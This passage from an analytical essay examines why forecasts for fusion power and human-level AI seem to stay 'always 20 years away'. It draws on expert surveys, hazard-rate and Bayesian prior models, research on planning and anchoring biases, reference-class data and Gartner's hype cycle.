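The headline dates use only the more optimistic of the two sets of answers and leave out those on full automation. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that this omission biased its result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, its later reanalysis of the 2023 data, combines the two sets.

Combining the forecasts for tasks and occupations must give a later date than 2047. The aggregate forecast for tasks reaches 50% in that year, but the one for occupations reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116. Any average of the two is therefore still below 50% in 2047.

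Researchers have come to expect both milestones sooner. The date for occupations moved 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024, and the gap between the two milestones shrank from 105 years to 69 and then to 56. But their answers still don't support a single date for human-level AI.

### Panels and crowds in 2026

More recent forecasts come from other groups, who were answering different questions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

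These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree by then that AGI exists. For the median expert, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, which puts the unconditional median date later than 2050. This is approximate, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly, but it makes the panel look more cautious than its headline date does.

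The panel expects AI to keep improving in the meantime. Its median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI system will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters' median is 2028, and the general public's is 2037. The experts thus expect about twenty years between AI systems that reach this software milestone and AI systems that outperform nearly all professionals in every desk job.

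A much smaller poll in October 2026 gave very different results. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning when AGI would arrive. Of these, 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so the median respondent put it no more than five years away. But Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than outperforming a top professional in every non-physical occupation. The percentages are also imprecise because the sample was so small.

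On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for an AI milestone can change at any time, whereas a survey's median changes only with a new round. The site has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and for the "first general AI system", which must also pass a robotics test. Both medians moved much earlier between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts based on the site's definitions have gone from 50 years away to five, but don't make clear over what period.

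In late July 2026, Metaculus listed a median date of August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The date for weakly general AI was later than it had been in August 2025, so it did not move in only one direction even during a period of rapid progress in AI. The AI Futures Project has also revised its dates since publishing *AI 2027*.

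### Kurzweil's 2029

Ray Kurzweil has kept the same date. Armstrong and Sotala quote him as saying that one of his "key (and consistent) predictions" is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which means convincing a human judge in a typed conversation that it is a person. Kurzweil gave the date in a 1999 book, when it was 30 years away, and repeated it in a 2024 book, when it was five years away.

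Kurzweil's date rests largely on the growth of computing power, and a date based on a trend is easier to keep while the trend continues. Grace noticed that he gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware. He may always have the trend in mind, or he may have settled on the date first, with the hardware argument making little difference to it.

In 2016 Kurzweil's date was 32 years earlier than the median in the AI Impacts survey. By December 2024 the difference was 13 years, because researchers' estimates had moved earlier while his date had stayed the same. This counts somewhat in Kurzweil's favor, but it doesn't show that he was right. His date is for passing a Turing test, which may be much easier than the survey's milestone of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

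The result also depends on how strict the test is. A computer that fools some judges in a short chat has done far less than one that holds up for hours against experts trying to expose it. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that machines would pass 30% of the time by 2000. Unless Kurzweil and his critics agree beforehand on the judges, the length of the conversation and the pass mark, both sides could claim after 2029 to have won.

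### From 50 years to 18

The estimates from these sources don't follow a single pattern. Researchers who told Michie in 1972 that human-level AI was 50 years away were predicting 2022. In 2022, the median date among AI researchers was 2059. The milestones and samples differ, but anyone who had kept saying "50 years" or "20 years" over most of that period would have kept pushing the date back, much as in the fusion joke.

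The surveys since 2016 show a different pattern. The predicted date barely changed for six years, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in a single year, and then another five years earlier.

Groups of forecasters have not settled on one date either. Recent medians include 2032 on Metaculus, 2042 in the AI Impacts survey and 2050 among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and each refers to a different milestone. The latest AI Impacts median is 18 years after the survey, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala often found in older predictions. But eight years earlier, the same survey had put the milestone 45 years away, so its forecast has not stayed a constant distance in the future.

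## When an unchanging estimate is correct reasoning

In some cases, a forecaster should say "20 years" every year, even though they may seem to have learned nothing. How far the estimate should move in a year without a breakthrough depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that researchers will reach the milestone in the coming year, given that they haven't reached it yet. It also depends on how well the forecaster knows that rate.

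### A known hazard rate

Suppose a forecaster knows that the hazard rate for some technology is a constant 5% a year. Waiting for the technology is like rolling a twenty-sided die once a year until one particular number comes up. The average wait is 20 rolls. After ten failed rolls, the average wait is still 20 more, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones.

To check this, let W be the expected wait in years. There is a 5% chance that the technology arrives within a year, in which case the wait is one year. There is a 95% chance that it doesn't, and after that year the forecaster faces the same expected wait as before, for a total of 1 + W. So W = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (1 + W), which gives W = 20.

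If she makes her forecast at the end of 2000, her expected arrival date is 2020. A year later, either the technology has arrived in 2001 or her expected date has become 2021. The average of the two dates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.05 × 2001 + 0.95 × 2021 = 2020. So her forecast has no bias, even though she is 95% sure that she will have to postpone it by a year. The likely one-year delay is balanced by the small chance that the technology arrives 19 years early.

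She may have to go on like this for a long time. The chance that the technology still hasn't arrived is 36% after 20 years and 13% (0.95<sup>40</sup>) after 40 years. About one forecaster in eight who knew the hazard rate exactly would therefore spend 40 years saying "20 years". (Her median wait is shorter than the average, at about 14 years, but it stands still in the same way.)

Her probability that the technology will arrive by a particular year does have to fall as that year gets closer and the technology still hasn't arrived. At the end of 2000, she gives it a 64% chance of arriving by 2020. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, that chance is down to 40%, and if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2019, it is 5%. Someone who keeps saying "20 years" without lowering the chance of arrival by 2020 has made a mistake.

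### An unknown hazard rate

Nobody knows the hazard rate for fusion power or human-level AI, so each year without success is also evidence of how hard the problem is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard rate is either 10% or 1% a year, with equal probability. Her expected wait is 55 years, the average of 10 years at the higher rate and 100 years at the lower. The chance of twenty years without success is 12% at the higher rate and 82% at the lower. After those twenty years, she should give the higher rate a probability of only 13%, and her expected remaining wait rises to 88 years.

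Forecasters can spread their belief over every possible hazard rate in the same way. The beta distribution Beta(1, b) is convenient for this. A larger b puts more weight on low hazard rates, and b = 1 makes all rates from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n years without success, Beta(1, b) becomes Beta(1, b + n). The chance of another m years without success is then (b + n) / (b + n + m). This equals one half when m = b + n, so the median remaining wait is b + n years.

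The table shows a forecaster who starts in 2000 with b = 20.

| Years without success | Chance of arrival in the coming year | Median remaining wait | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 20 years | 2020 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 30 years | 2040 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 40 years | 2060 |
| 40 | 1.6% | 60 years | 2100 |

For this forecaster, repeating "20 years" would be too optimistic. Her median date should move two years later for every year that passes. (She has to use the median, because very long waits remain likely enough to make the average infinite.)

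In the fusion briefings that Turchi remembered, the predicted wait always equalled the age of the programme. This happens when b is close to zero, meaning that the forecaster started with almost no idea how long the work would take. Turchi described fusion as a problem in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time", and he suspected that optimism and enthusiasm had driven the promises. He may well have been right, since nobody suggests that the briefers calculated their dates this way. But someone reasoning correctly from very little knowledge would have given the same dates, so the pattern alone doesn't prove bias.

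### The Lindy effect

Statisticians know this lengthening from other subjects. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) defines the effect as a tendency for things with longer pasts to have longer futures. A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. For an unfinished technology, the effect applies to the period without it, so a longer wait so far suggests a longer wait to come.

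Ord shows that the Lindy effect can occur without survivors becoming tougher with age, although people often explain it that way. If books differ in how likely they are to go out of print each year, the weak ones disappear early, and most of the old ones that remain were strong from the start. In the same way, after 50 years forecasters have more reason to think that building a fusion reactor was hard all along, even though the passing years haven't made it harder.

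The effect has limits. If a forecaster is certain that the hazard rate is at least 2%, her median wait cannot exceed about 35 years, however long she has already waited. The hazard rate may also rise over time, since research budgets and tools tend to improve. Ord finds that the wait can still lengthen if the rate rises steadily at an unknown speed. If it rises in a straight line from zero, the median remaining wait tends towards about 41% of the time already spent, which is 8 years after 20 and 17 years after 40. But if the rate grows exponentially, the median wait stops lengthening and settles at roughly one doubling time of the rate, so a yearly chance that doubles every 20 years eventually leads to a steady estimate of 20 years.

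The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed estimating how long something will last from its age alone. He argued that, unless we have a reason to think otherwise, we are equally likely to be seeing it in the first or the second half of its life, so the median remaining time equals its age. Ord reports that 44 Broadway plays were running on the day Gott's paper appeared, and that 42 had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95% ranges.

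*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that the ranges are so wide that anyone could have matched this success. For the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, Gott's range ran from about 3 to 4,800 more years. For fusion research, which is about 70 years old, the same rule gives a 10% chance of waiting more than another 630 years. Ord also points out that an estimate can be too high as often as it is too low and still be poor. Gott's rule achieves that balance for human lives, yet it predicts that an 80-year-old will live another 80 years. The age of a research programme is a reasonable guide to how much longer it will take only for someone who knows almost nothing else about it.

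### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) applied this mathematics to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much work had gone into the field and that AGI still didn't exist. He then asked what that person should believe in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

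Setting b = 1 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. That is too optimistic for an ambitious research project, and it makes the 2036 forecast too high as well. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose four inputs.

| Input | What it determines | Davidson's preferred values |
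|---|---|---|
| Start date | When failures begin to count | Mainly 1956 |
| Trial | How much effort counts as one attempt | A year, or a fixed percentage increase in research or computing power |
| First-trial probability | The chance that the first attempt succeeds | 1/1000 to 1/100, centred on 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How firmly the forecaster holds that probability | 0.5 to 1 |

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the starting distribution is Beta(1, N − 1). The forecaster in the earlier example had b = 20, so the first-trial probability was 1/21.

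Davidson looked for suitable first-trial probabilities in the history of other hard problems. For example, mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 notable conjectures each year, and 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved took a median of 75 years. He considered all these comparisons fairly weak. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if each trial is a year. This rises to 8% if trials measure research effort and 15% if they measure computing power, because both were growing quickly, so each year contained more trials. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

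The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the closer she comes to treating the hazard rate as known, and the less each failure lowers her estimate. Suppose she starts with an annual probability of 1/100 and then sees 50 years of failure. With ten virtual successes, her estimate falls only to 1/105, almost as if she had known the rate all along. With one, it falls to 1/150, and with a tenth of one, to 1/600. Davidson preferred one virtual success because he thought the drop to 1/105 too small and the drop to 1/600 too large.

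Forecasters who expected a long wait from the start also learn less from failure. With Davidson's central starting estimate of a 1/300 chance per year, 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. He therefore concluded that the failure so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by then below about 5% would need to have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds of years or more.

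One could object that the count of failures should start much earlier, say in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. That would cut the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%. Davidson replied that ancient years should count for much less because technology was advancing so slowly, and with that correction the chance in his central case is about 3%.

Davidson himself raises a more serious objection, that the method leaves out how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are getting closer. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems were far from AGI. But it can also make them too low. After ChatGPT came out, AI researchers moved their median date much earlier, while Davidson's isolated forecaster would have heard only that another year had passed without AGI, with some growth in research and computing power. The method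 gives only a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the technology.

### A project in stages

The die example also ignores that most large projects can't succeed in a single lucky year. Suppose a project has four stages that researchers must complete in order, and each stage, once begun, has a known 10% chance of being completed in any given year. Each stage takes ten years on average, so the expected wait is 40 years at the start. It stays at 40 until researchers complete the first stage, then drops immediately to 30.

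| Year | Stages completed | Expected wait | Expected arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0 | 40 years | 2040 |
| 2011 | 0 | 40 years | 2051 |
| 2012 | 1 | 30 years | 2042 |
| 2024 | 1 | 30 years | 2054 |
| 2025 | 2 | 20 years | 2045 |

The predicted arrival date moves later for years at a time and then jumps earlier. By 2025 it is five years later than the first forecast, although the project is halfway done and nobody has made a mistake. If every stage took exactly ten years, the predicted date would stay at 2040.

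A project with several stages is much less likely to finish early. A one-step project with the same expected wait of 40 years has a 22% chance of finishing in its first decade, compared with about 1% for the four-stage project.

An unchanging estimate would be wrong for an outsider who knows about the four stages but can't tell which are complete. If the technology hasn't arrived after 40 years, the project has probably got through some of the stages, so she should expect about 17.5 more years, not 40. This conclusion depends on her knowing how hard the stages are. Davidson tested models with several steps of unknown difficulty, in which the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, peaks and then slowly declines. After a few decades, their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because the number of steps left was still uncertain.

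Forecasters can also discover stages they hadn't counted. If researchers complete one stage and find that another is needed, the expected wait can return to what it was, even though the work has advanced. This can justify an unchanged estimate once or twice, but a forecaster whose field keeps running into new obstacles should start to allow time for ones that haven't been found yet.

To judge an unchanging estimate, readers need a list of the stages the forecaster expected, written before the work was done. Whether the laser ignition of December 2022 should have brought a fusion forecast forward depends on whether the forecaster had counted it as a step towards a power plant. Turchi notes that engineers working on electric rocket propulsion could quickly build and test many designs, so they could measure progress by something other than the years passed. He fears that useful fusion experiments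 may be too large and expensive to repeat that often.

### Testing whether a forecaster is learning

An estimate can also stay the same because the forecaster is slow to change her mind. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) gives a way to detect this from the forecasts alone. If a forecaster uses everything she knows, nobody should be able to predict her next revision from her last one. Suppose good news justifies cutting an estimate from 40 years to 30, but she cuts it to 37, then 34, then 30. After the first cut, anyone who knew her habits could predict the others, so she should have made the whole change at once.

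Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as the ones before them. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as if they disliked large, sudden changes.

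This test is easy to misuse on arrival dates. A forecaster who knows that the hazard rate is 5% a year moves her predicted date one year later every year until the technology arrives. Her revisions up to then look perfectly predictable, and someone applying the test carelessly would wrongly conclude that she was failing to update. Her expected revision is zero, because each year there is also a 5% chance that the technology arrives and the date moves 19 years earlier. A fair test needs forecasts for many technologies, including ones that have arrived, or evidence of what forecasters did after a milestone.

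A second test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty disappears. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure. For anyone who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Forecasters are overreacting if they keep changing their minds without becoming surer, and are probably not learning from evidence if they become very sure while hardly changing their minds.

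The same rule works for an expected date if we use its variance, the average squared distance between the possible dates and the expected one. With a hazard rate of 5% a year, the expected date moves one year later with probability 95% and 19 years earlier with probability 5%, so the expected squared movement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 361 = 19. The variance is 380 until the technology arrives and zero afterwards, so its expected value a year later is 0.95 × 380 = 361, which is also a fall of 19.

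The rule holds on average, so a single technology is weak evidence of whether forecasters are updating correctly. Augenblick and Rabin prove that one series of very small movements is never enough to show that someone is updating incorrectly. Their example also involves a hazard rate: on any day before an election, a politician might make a gaffe that ends their chance of winning. Each day without one raises the chance of victory slightly, so if the gaffe never happens, an observer who reasons perfectly will reach certainty in tiny steps.

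The test requires forecasters to publish a range as well as a date, because even wild swings could be reasonable for someone who is uncertain enough. Suppose a panel says "20 years away" every year for 40 years, while the standard deviation of its forecast (the square root of the variance) shrinks from 20 years to 5. The variance has fallen by 375, but the predicted date has slipped by one year 40 times, which gives a total squared movement of only 40. If many panels did this, they would be growing more confident than their evidence allowed.

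A range that never narrows can be correct. *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2024) found strong evidence that forecasters become surer as the event they are predicting approaches, as they should when the event has a known date. But if a technology's arrival has a constant hazard rate, the expected wait stays the same as time passes, so the forecaster has no reason to become surer.

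People sometimes revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer a possible explanation for both this and the economists' slow revisions. In an experiment and in betting and financial markets, they found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Another year without fusion is weak evidence, while a completed stage is usually strong evidence. If technology forecasters react this way, they will lengthen their estimates too much in quiet years and shorten them too little after a real advance. However, none of these studies tested forecasts made decades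 ahead.

### Technologies that dropped off the list

Even correct forecasts would produce a list of technologies that are "always 20 years away". Suppose each of 100 technologies has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and experts correctly say "20 years" about every one that is still missing. After 40 years, about 87 have arrived and 13 haven't. Someone who looks only at those 13 will see four decades of failed predictions, although the average wait for all 100 technologies is the 20 years experts predicted.

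People joke about the 13 technologies that haven't arrived and forget the 87 that have, just as they forgot the wait for electric rocket propulsion once spacecraft began to use it. Searching the literature for phrases like "always 20 years away" introduces the same bias, because authors rarely write that about something they can already buy.

If some problems are harder than others, the technologies still on the list should get longer estimates than they had at the start. Suppose 50 of the 100 technologies have a hazard rate of 10% and the other 50 have a rate of 2%. After 40 years, about 22 of the harder ones and probably at most one of the easier ones will still be missing. An expert who couldn't tell them apart at the start should now conclude that any technology still missing is almost certainly one of the harder ones, with an expected wait of nearly 50 years.

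Lists of successes have the opposite bias. Scientists had achieved all 11 of Davidson's ambitious goals, so the median of 75 years excludes goals that people are still working towards or have abandoned. He tried to correct for this by using a first-trial probability of 1/300 instead of 1/50, but without a list of failures he had to guess the size of the correction.

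## Biases and incentives that hold estimates in place

Forecasters who reason correctly may repeat "20 years" for decades, but forecasters may also do this because they ignore past delays, copy other people's figures or want to protect a budget. Psychologists have tested some of these causes in experiments, while others are only plausible.

### The planning fallacy

People often feel sure their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it by asking 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56, and only 30% finished by the date they had given. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted assuming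 everything went as badly as possible. *Backward planning*, a later paper, lists studies that found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work.

The students had missed deadlines before, but they rarely thought about them. When Buehler and colleagues had another group think aloud while predicting, 71% of the thoughts were plans for the task, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about what might go wrong. A further experiment, with a computer assignment that took about an hour, tested whether reminders would help.

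| What students did before predicting | Predicted days until finished | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Recalled when they had finished similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Also described how this one could finish at their usual time | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

Remembering past delays did little to change students' predictions until they had to connect those delays with the new task. Those who finished late tended to blame something temporary and specific to that assignment, which gave them no reason to expect a delay next time. A fusion researcher who blames a missed date on one government's budget cut reasons the same way. The explanation may be true, but it helps with the next forecast only if the researcher also asks how often budgets get cut.

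The planning fallacy makes estimates too short, but it doesn't keep the predicted number of years remaining constant. The thesis students expected to need about 61% of the time they actually took. A forecaster with the same bias would predict 31 years when a technology is 50 years away, and 18 years when it is 30 years away. Her predicted arrival date would slip by about four years per decade, but her estimate of the years remaining would still fall by about six. That estimate would stay constant only if the actual time remaining did too. The 61% is only an illustration, because a student's thesis is very different from the next fifty years of a field.

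### Anchoring and herding

Anchoring means keeping an estimate too close to a number seen earlier. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People who saw 10 then gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw 65 gave 45%.

Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2018), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, tested whether the anchoring effect wears off. Participants estimated how long they would take to judge 400 comparisons between two-digit numbers, and were paid partly for the accuracy of their estimates. Before the first of three rounds, the experimenters asked some of them whether they would need more or less than a certain number of minutes. Both high and low anchors shifted the estimates. The effect weakened slightly over the three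 rounds but stayed statistically significant, except in the low-anchor group's third round. Participants who saw no anchor stayed close to their own first guess. None of the participants received feedback on their accuracy, and people who forecast technologies decades ahead don't get it either.

*An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) reports that irrelevant numbers, or anchors, influence software professionals even when they are told to ignore them. Mair and Shepperd (2014) combined seven experiments with 410 participants and found that the anchor explained about a quarter of the variation in estimates. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Aranda (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, reviews an experiment in which researchers paid 46 outsourcing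 companies to estimate the same five projects. Lorko and colleagues describe its anchoring effects as relatively small, possibly because the companies knew that accurate estimates could bring them more work.

Anchoring holds in place whichever number people remember from a technology forecast. People who remember "fusion is 30 years away" keep estimating 30 years as time passes, while people who remember "2040" keep that date, so their estimate of the years remaining shrinks normally.

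Forecasters who anchor on the last published number of years can delay a change in the estimate for a long time, but they can't prevent it as long as they give the evidence some weight. Suppose the published figure is 30 years, the evidence now supports 10, and each new forecaster gives the last published figure a weight of 80% and the evidence 20%. The first forecaster predicts 26 years (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10), the second 23, and the fifth 17.

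Experts who read the same sources may also herd, or move towards each other's figures. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems. If n experts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 experts is about as reliable as that of two independent ones.

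There is some evidence of copying in fusion, where many of the commercial-plant estimates that Takeda and colleagues collected came from authors repeating or disputing the joke that fusion is always decades away. Copying is a weaker explanation for AI, because it should make predictions similar, and published dates are often fifty years apart. Sarma and colleagues add that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

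### Dates that attract money and escape checking

A more cynical explanation is that experts choose a date near enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala mention this as one of two common explanations for poor AI predictions.

A simple model shows why a researcher's incentives would keep her estimate the same. Suppose the support she gains from a prediction and the penalty she expects for missing the date both start at 100. For each extra year she says the technology will take, the support falls by 3% and the penalty falls by 10%, because by then she may have retired and others may have forgotten her prediction.

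| Promised wait | Support gained | Expected penalty | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 86 | 59 | 27 |
| 10 years | 74 | 35 | 39 |
| 17 years | 60 | 17 | 43 |
| 30 years | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 50 years | 22 | 1 | 21 |

The best promise is about 17 years. The percentages are invented, but the calculation doesn't use the current year or the state of the research, so if the incentives stay the same, the best promise is the same in 1990 and 2020.

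A funding incentive would explain an unchanging figure better than the planning fallacy or anchoring does, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Armstrong and Sotala offer no direct evidence of this motive, only a cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead, which habit or anchoring could also produce. A direct test would compare what the same experts write in funding applications with what they say anonymously.

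People can also be too optimistic without a motive such as winning research funding. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the study would check their predictions and told others only that it was about student activities. Both groups were equally optimistic, so the students seem to have believed their predictions. On average, they were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time, but only 37% did.

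The need for money does not always lead people to promise something 20 years away. The Department of Energy opposed an early version of the 1980 fusion bill as too ambitious, although the bill promised it a larger budget. Helion has given a date of 2028, which is soon enough for everyone involved to check. Private investors may be less patient than governments, which would make a nearer date more profitable despite the risk of missing it. Because such interests are hard to measure from outside, Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

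### Who volunteers a date

Published predictions can keep putting a technology the same number of years away even if every forecaster is honest and keeps to a fixed date. In a field of 1,000 researchers, for example, 200 might expect a breakthrough in 20 years and 800 might expect it in 60. If 20% of the first group publish a prediction but only 2% of the second group do, readers will see 40 predictions of 20 years and 16 of 60 years. The 20-year view would then make up 71% of published predictions, although only 20% of researchers hold it.

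A technology can stay 20 years away in the published literature even if no forecaster changes their prediction. For example, a group of optimists might predict in 1990 that it will arrive in 2010. By 2010 they have retired or stopped making predictions, and a new group of optimists predicts 2030.

AI in the early 1970s seems to fit this pattern, since Darrach declared in print that human-level AI was imminent, while most researchers in Michie's poll expected a long wait. Surveys reduce the problem but don't remove it, because people can decline to answer.

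Selection also happens when people choose their field, which may be why AGI researchers tend to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. Specialists in neighbouring fields have less invested in the answer, but their estimates may be too late. Buehler and colleagues tested something similar by asking other students to predict when the students with the computer assignment would finish. These observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. They predicted 8.5 days on average, while the students doing the work predicted 5.5 and took 6.8.

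The observers were therefore too pessimistic, and their errors were no smaller. Armstrong and Sotala cite the same study for their claim that managers are often good at estimating the length of projects they aren't involved in, but the study doesn't support it. Specialists in neighbouring fields will probably give later dates than insiders, but no one has shown that those dates are more accurate.

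### How the question is asked

Survey researchers can ask experts for the number of years within which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives within a given number of years. The answers should agree, so an expert who answers "40 years" to the first question should answer "50%" when asked about the next 40 years.

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Those asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 40 years. Others, asked how likely it was to arrive within 40 years, gave a median of only 30%. Perhaps people asked for a year imagine how the milestone will be reached, while those asked for a probability also consider that it might not be.

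Rounding can keep estimates the same from survey to survey, though repeating the same question wording does not. A forecaster who firmly expects a technology in 2040 but rounds the wait to the nearest ten years will say "20 years" every year from 2016 to 2025, then "10 years" in 2026. Asking for a calendar year makes this less likely, though people round calendar years too.

### Forecasting from similar projects

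The standard remedy for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting, which predicts a project's duration from how long similar projects took. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay, advises people to ignore everything special about their project and, ideally, to ask an experienced outsider. In Lorko and colleagues' experiment, the average of past durations was more accurate than the participants' own estimates.

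Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, provide data for such a forecast. They timed 13 technologies from the first laboratory prototype to widespread commercial use, which they defined as 20% of the peak number in use for consumer products and 20% of peak installed capacity for power plants. The median time was 32 years, and times ranged from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. The median for the four electricity generation technologies was 43 years.

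| Technology and country | Invention | Widespread use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1997 | 40 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbines, UK | 1949 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar panels, Germany | 1954 | 2009 | 55 |

To apply these figures to fusion, a forecaster has to decide when to start counting. Gross and colleagues start solar power with a silicon cell built in 1954, not with the discovery of the underlying effect in the 1870s. If the equivalent for fusion is the laser ignition of December 2022, a wait of 43 years would put widespread use in 2065. The four technologies took a median of 24 years to reach the market, so the first commercial fusion plant would come in 2046. But if the equivalent is an experiment from the 1950s, fusion has already taken longer than all four, and we can't use their record to estimate how much longer it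 will take.

The main objection to reference-class forecasting is that the choice of class determines the forecast. With 2022 as the starting year, the same paper supports very different dates for fusion depending on the class chosen.

| Reference class | Duration | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Nine consumer and end-use products | 27 years (median) | 2049 |
| All 13 technologies | 32 years (median) | 2054 |
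| Four ways of generating electricity | 43 years (median) | 2065 |
| Groups of energy technologies becoming dominant worldwide | 80 to 130 years | 2102 to 2152 |

The last row comes from earlier research that Gross and colleagues cite and uses a more demanding milestone. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* uses an easier one, the end of the early period of experimentation and market formation, and finds an average of 22 years for 16 technologies. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the milestone rather than the class.

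Fusion is more like nuclear and wind power than like televisions, because power plants last for decades and take time to scale up. But comparing it only with power technologies leaves just four cases, all successes. Adding four equally relevant technologies that never reached the market would lower fusion's estimated chance of ever becoming widespread to 50%. Gross and colleagues left out failures partly because good data on them were hard to find.

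Finding a reference class for human-level AI is even harder, as Davidson's weak comparisons showed. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between work that mainly needs effort and money and work that needs a new idea. Past durations are a better guide to work that mainly needs effort and money, so they should be more useful for estimating how long fusion will take to go from a working prototype to widespread use than for estimating when a missing discovery will be made.

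Even a well-chosen reference class mainly corrects a bias towards early dates. The students who connected past assignments with the new one stopped being too optimistic on average, but their typical error was no smaller, because some of them predicted dates that were too late. If they had assumed they would finish at their usual time, about a day before the deadline, they would have been far too pessimistic. *Planning Fallacy* overstates this evidence when it says the outsider's answer "is true". Forecasters can at least choose the class before they calculate the date, and also publish the results for other reasonable classes.

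## How waves of publicity shift estimates

Anchoring and funding incentives can affect forecasters in any year, but publicity comes in waves. While a technology is in the news, investors want to fund it and reporters ask its developers when it will be ready. After a few missed dates, attention moves elsewhere. The best-known description of this pattern is the hype cycle, a curve introduced in 1995 by Gartner, a research and advisory company. Gartner also publishes a record of arrival estimates in yearly lists that give each technology's expected time to adoption.

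### Gartner's hype cycle

The curve rises steeply to a peak, falls into a trough, and then climbs gently to a plateau.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, usually before a usable product exists |
| Peak of inflated expectations | The press reports early successes, and start-ups multiply |
| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail, interest wanes, and suppliers merge or close |
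| Slope of enlightenment | Companies learn what the technology is good for, with adoption often well below 5% at first |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption takes off, typically at about 30% of the intended users |

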